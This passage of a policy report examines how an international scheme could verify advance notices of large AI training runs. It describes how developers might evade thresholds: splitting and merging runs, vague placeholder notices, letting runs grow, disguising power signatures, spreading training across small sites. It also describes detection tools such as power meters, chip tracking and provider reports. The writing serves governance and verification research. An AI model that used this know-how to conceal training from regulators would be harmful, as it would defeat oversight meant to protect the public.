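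A developer might also file a vaguer placeholder, such as "a large run in the second quarter" at a site still to be chosen, to reserve its place early, then supply the real details the day before training. Developers may not know every detail exactly a month ahead, so the agency should accept estimates, but the 30 days should begin only when the notice contains a start date, a compute figure and a site. An amendment that moves one of these far outside its band just before the start should prompt questions. If a developer makes such amendments repeatedly, its government could require it to restart the 30 days.

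Splitting a run is harder to recognise because honest developers also train in separate pieces. *K2-Horizon* describes training copies of its largest model separately with reinforcement learning in five subjects, then merging their weights into one model in a few minutes. A developer could use the same technique to stay below a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP. If it pre-trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trained each of five copies with another 5 × 10²⁴, each copy would have used 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the merged model would have used 1.15 × 10²⁶ in total.

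A model's total compute should include the training of every copy merged into it, with shared pre-training counted once. Developers would have to record which saved copy each stage started from and which copies they later combined. If several stages start from the same copy and each falls just below the threshold, the home government should ask whether the developer plans to merge the resulting copies and therefore has to give notice.

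Finally, a developer could plan a run just below the threshold and let it grow. It would have to stop and give notice before crossing, but it might claim that the growth was a surprise and that stopping would waste an expensive cluster. A safety margin would remove most of the temptation to do this. Since estimates may be off by 30%, the rule could require notice of any run whose estimate plus 30% exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cover runs planned above about 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same margin should apply at 10²⁷ FLOP, so that a developer cannot plan for 9.9 × 10²⁶, give only 24 hours' notice and extend the run a week later.

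Some developers would then plan for 7.6 × 10²⁵ instead, but their runs would have to grow by almost a third to cross the threshold, and growth that large is much harder to pass off as an accident. If a developer's runs regularly grew that much, its government could require it to give notice at a lower figure until its estimates improved.

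## Checking notices and finding runs that were not notified

A government can question a notice that looks wrong, but it may never learn of a run for which the developer sent no notice. Missile-launch notification largely avoids this problem because the country expecting the notice owns early-warning satellites that detect a missile within moments of launch. No comparable sensor detects that a data centre has begun a training run. The developer, its compute provider or its own government holds most of the evidence.

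*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors. They have to check that the work a company declares is what it really did, and that it did nothing else, either in data centres they know about or in hidden ones. A missile-warning satellite does both for launches, but for training runs an agency would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

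### What could stand in for the satellites

| Evidence | What it shows | When it is available | Does it separate training from serving users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres, with their cooling and power equipment | During construction, often long before a run | No |
| Chip inventories | How many chips an owner has, and where | When owners report or inspectors count | No |
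| Electricity company records | A site's total power use | After each meter reading | No |
| A fast power meter at the site | The rhythm of the computation | Within minutes or hours | Usually, in simulations |
| Compute providers' usage reports | Chip-hours used by each customer | After the reporting period | Only partly |
| Chip logs and repeated calculations | Which model the chips trained, and how | Up to several months later | Yes, once the technology is ready |
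| Whistle-blowers and interviews | What staff know about plans and omissions | At any time, even before a run | Yes, if the person knows the project |
| Intelligence | Potentially any of these | Unpredictable | Sometimes |

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is slightly longer than the longest run Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense. A single site too small for satellites to recognise is therefore also too small for most runs the rule would cover.

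Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their 10-megawatt figure rests on one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could follow new chips from the factory. Older chips are harder to find. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner but had identified the buildings housing only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

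Inspectors can compare serial numbers in a data centre with sales records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits as highly effective but too expensive to be routine. It also describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled chips to China and showed inspectors dummy servers in place of the real ones. Inspectors therefore need to count the machines and check that they work, though even an accurate count shows only what an owner could train.

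### What a power meter can reveal

Total electricity use is a poor sign of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can draw similar amounts of power. Second-to-second changes in power use are more informative. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which takes less power. They repeat this cycle about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls with it.

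*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping sections, finds the strongest rhythms in each, and looks for one that continues smoothly from section to section. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without training. It needs only two meter readings a second.

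A 1% error rate on each five-minute result would still produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Combining many of these results into a single judgement reduced false alarms to about one site in a thousand. In simulations of eight ways to disguise a run, a day of readings still exposed 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In a small real training test, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

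This is the closest equivalent to a missile-warning satellite, but it has not yet been tested on a real data centre. The researchers had no power readings from one, and they built their own model of how power varies when a site serves users. Some ordinary work also has a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used real measurements and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, but the measurements came from a much faster probe attached to a single chip.

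Inspectors also need permission to install a meter, so meters can help only at sites they already know about. Some of the compute that counts towards a threshold may not look like training. Chips do much the same work when they generate synthetic data, or a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, as when they answer users' questions. A power meter could miss much of this work even if it detected every pre-training run.

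### Logs, traffic records and people

Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a copy of part of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and repeat some of the training to check that it produced the saved copies. They could then find a prohibited run from the previous few months. However, the method needs secure software on the chips, which many older chips cannot support.

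Scher and Thiergart consider repeating part of the work an important way to check what a company declares, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust with some of the developer's most valuable secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would take a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator could later show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. The design is still schematic. Scher and Thiergart expect most technical methods to take years to develop, but they think physical access for inspectors could often substitute in the meantime.

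Anyone who works on a large run might notice that it had not been notified, and some would know about the run before it started. Among the other evidence in the table, only intelligence could reveal an undeclared plan that early. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts leave out many data-centre workers and suppliers. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and AI may reduce the number of people such projects need.

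National intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its cooperation. The IAEA has often first learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. An international AI agency would probably depend on its members' intelligence in the same way, and would have to judge evidence from governments that may be rivals of the country they accuse.

### Comparing a notice with the provider's report

The most practical check is to compare the developer's advance notice with the provider's later report. The home government should do this, since the agency has only a summary of the notice. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors check how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, which would make the provider's figures more reliable.

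The specimen notice is for a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 800,000 H100-equivalents from 10 March to 21 May 2027, which should use about 1.4 billion chip-hours. To check it, the government looks for the provider's records of those chips on those dates, adds any records from other providers that belong to the same run, and compares the total with the plan.

| Result | What the provider reports | Possible innocent explanation | What the government does |
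|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and report agree | The same chips, busy until 24 May | A few days lost to machine failures | Closes the case |
| Notice without a run | No large job on those chips | The developer cancelled the run or moved it | Asks for the missing withdrawal or amendment |
| Run without a notice | Another customer used 100,000 chips for 60 days | The customer was serving users or training several small models | Asks what the chips were doing |
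| Run larger than notified | The original 800,000 chips, still busy on 30 June | The developer began serving users after training ended | Asks for the end date and final compute |

Comparing chip-hours works better than comparing FLOP. If the provider does not know the utilisation and assumes anything from 20% to 60%, 1.4 billion chip-hours could mean anywhere from 1 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too wide a range to show whether the developer kept within 30% of its plan. But the chip-hours in the last row come to about 2.15 billion, 55% more than planned, and the government can see that without knowing the utilisation. The comparison would still miss a developer that got much more computation out of each chip than it had forecast. Only the developer's logs or a provider's detailed records could show that.

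Every operation uses energy, so electricity bills offer a rough second check on a run's size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how well power readings can put a limit on how much computing could be hidden. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the planned run would use 1.4 terawatt-hours and the longer one about 2.15. The bill can show that the chips stayed busy until 30 June, but not that they were still training.

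The least worrying mismatch is usually a notice with no matching run, but the government should check that the developer did not train the model elsewhere. Runs that were never notified are the hardest mismatch to recognise. At 60% utilisation, a customer could reach 10²⁶ FLOP with about 46 million chip-hours, which a company answering users' questions on 200,000 chips uses in ten days. Provider reports alone would therefore flag every large AI company constantly.

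Advance notices make that list manageable. The government can set aside the chip-hours that belong to notified runs and ask each company to account for the rest. It can also tell inspectors when a notified run will start, so that they can record its power use and learn what training looks like at that site. The provider's later report gives developers a reason to send notices, because someone may use it to find a run they left out. Without that report, the government would have no routine way to tell a developer that trained nothing from one that trained without giving notice. The report also lets the government measure a run, but it needs the notice to tell whether the run grew beyond its plan.

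### Developers that own their chips

When the developer owns the data centre, a match between its notice and its usage report may show only that its staff were consistent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes more generally that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

The best outside evidence comes from the developer's suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes collecting several years of sales records from makers of chips and servers. It also notes that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. But an electricity company's records will not show all the power used at a site that generates some of its own. For the largest company-owned sites, a sealed meter and occasional visits would be more useful than more reporting by the company.

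### Runs outside the member states

A country that has not joined the scheme does not have to give notice of its training runs. Members can still look for large data centres there by satellite, track chip sales and use intelligence, but they will mostly learn what the country could train, not when it is training.

Members can do more about their own companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent machines in another country to get around some checks. The duty to notify should therefore apply to members' developers wherever they train. The provider abroad may refuse to send a report, but the developer's accounts should still show what it paid. An agency that included every country with large numbers of advanced chips could work without many of the others.

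### Runs spread over small sites

Newer training methods need far less communication between chips, so a developer could in principle spread a run over many small sites that would not be recognisable in satellite images. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to study how serious this gap is for MIRI's draft treaty and existing laws.

Rahman found that such a network could exceed every compute threshold now in law or under discussion, even if each site were too small for any registration rule yet proposed. But the cost rises steeply with the size of the run. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take thousands of sites and about $3.8 billion of hardware, and the model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with a fifth of the compute. The estimate is uncertain at this scale, because the largest published run of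 this kind used about 200 times less compute.

Rahman recommends a register of chips and their locations, rewards for whistle-blowers, short-notice inspections, and registration rules based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Monitoring internet traffic would help little. A large network needs many people to install and maintain it, and inspecting one site may lead to others. Rahman expects the register and whistle-blowers to work well against companies but less well against governments, which can put more pressure on their staff.

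MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, concludes more confidently that these measures together make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. It also estimates that the memory rule would nearly double the cost, whereas Rahman's paper estimates an increase of about 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman's more cautious view of what a determined government could do seems safer to rely on.

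The gap matters more for MIRI's treaty than for a notice rule, because a developer might pay heavily to escape a ban but has little reason to spend billions of dollars on a worse model to avoid sending a notice. MIRI would register clusters equivalent to only 16 H100s, which would be out of proportion for a rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. Runs divided among several medium-sized data centres are a more realistic concern. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could contribute to a much larger run. The duty to send one notice for the whole run covers these cases, and governments could use provider reports to help find them by adding up each customer's use across sites.

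### What an agency can do about a mismatch

Most mismatches will probably have ordinary causes, such as a late amendment or a customer that began serving users on its training chips. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. An agency that only receives notices has no power to order a shutdown, but it could still take several steps:

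1. It asks the home government privately for an explanation, with a deadline of perhaps 14 days.
2. If the answer is incomplete, it asks for the provider's chip-hours and any amendments, and asks the developer to open its sealed notice.
3. It proposes a visit or interviews with staff, which the government may refuse.
4. It tells the other members what it has established, what remains uncertain and whether the government cooperated.

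The agency should make the private query even when the evidence looks strong. A mistaken public accusation could make governments less willing to share anything. A member that supplied secret intelligence may also object to the agency revealing it, so the agency may sometimes have to ask a question without explaining why.

Reporting duties can also help show who was responsible for a missing notice. If a provider reports a large run but the developer sent no notice, the developer is probably at fault. If the provider also failed to report the run, it may have been careless or may have helped to hide the run. Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. A government that finds and reports a violation on its own territory probably did not order it, while one that stays silent about a run it should have noticed invites suspicion.

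In a voluntary scheme, the strongest step available may be to tell the other members that a country did not give notice of a run. They could then stop sharing their own notices with that country or raise the matter through diplomats. The scheme would work better if each member made notices compulsory under its own law, because governments could then fine companies that failed to give notice, even if no international body could punish a government.

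Checks would probably find late notices, forgotten amendments and many undeclared runs at commercial cloud companies. They would be unlikely to find every secret government project, and members may be left unsure about one another, as they are under the Hague Code. Missed cases matter less under a notice rule than under a ban, because a missed notice leaves other governments less time to prepare, while a single missed violation could defeat the purpose of a ban. A notice rule can therefore start with the imperfect checks available now, but a ban would need much stronger ones from the beginning.
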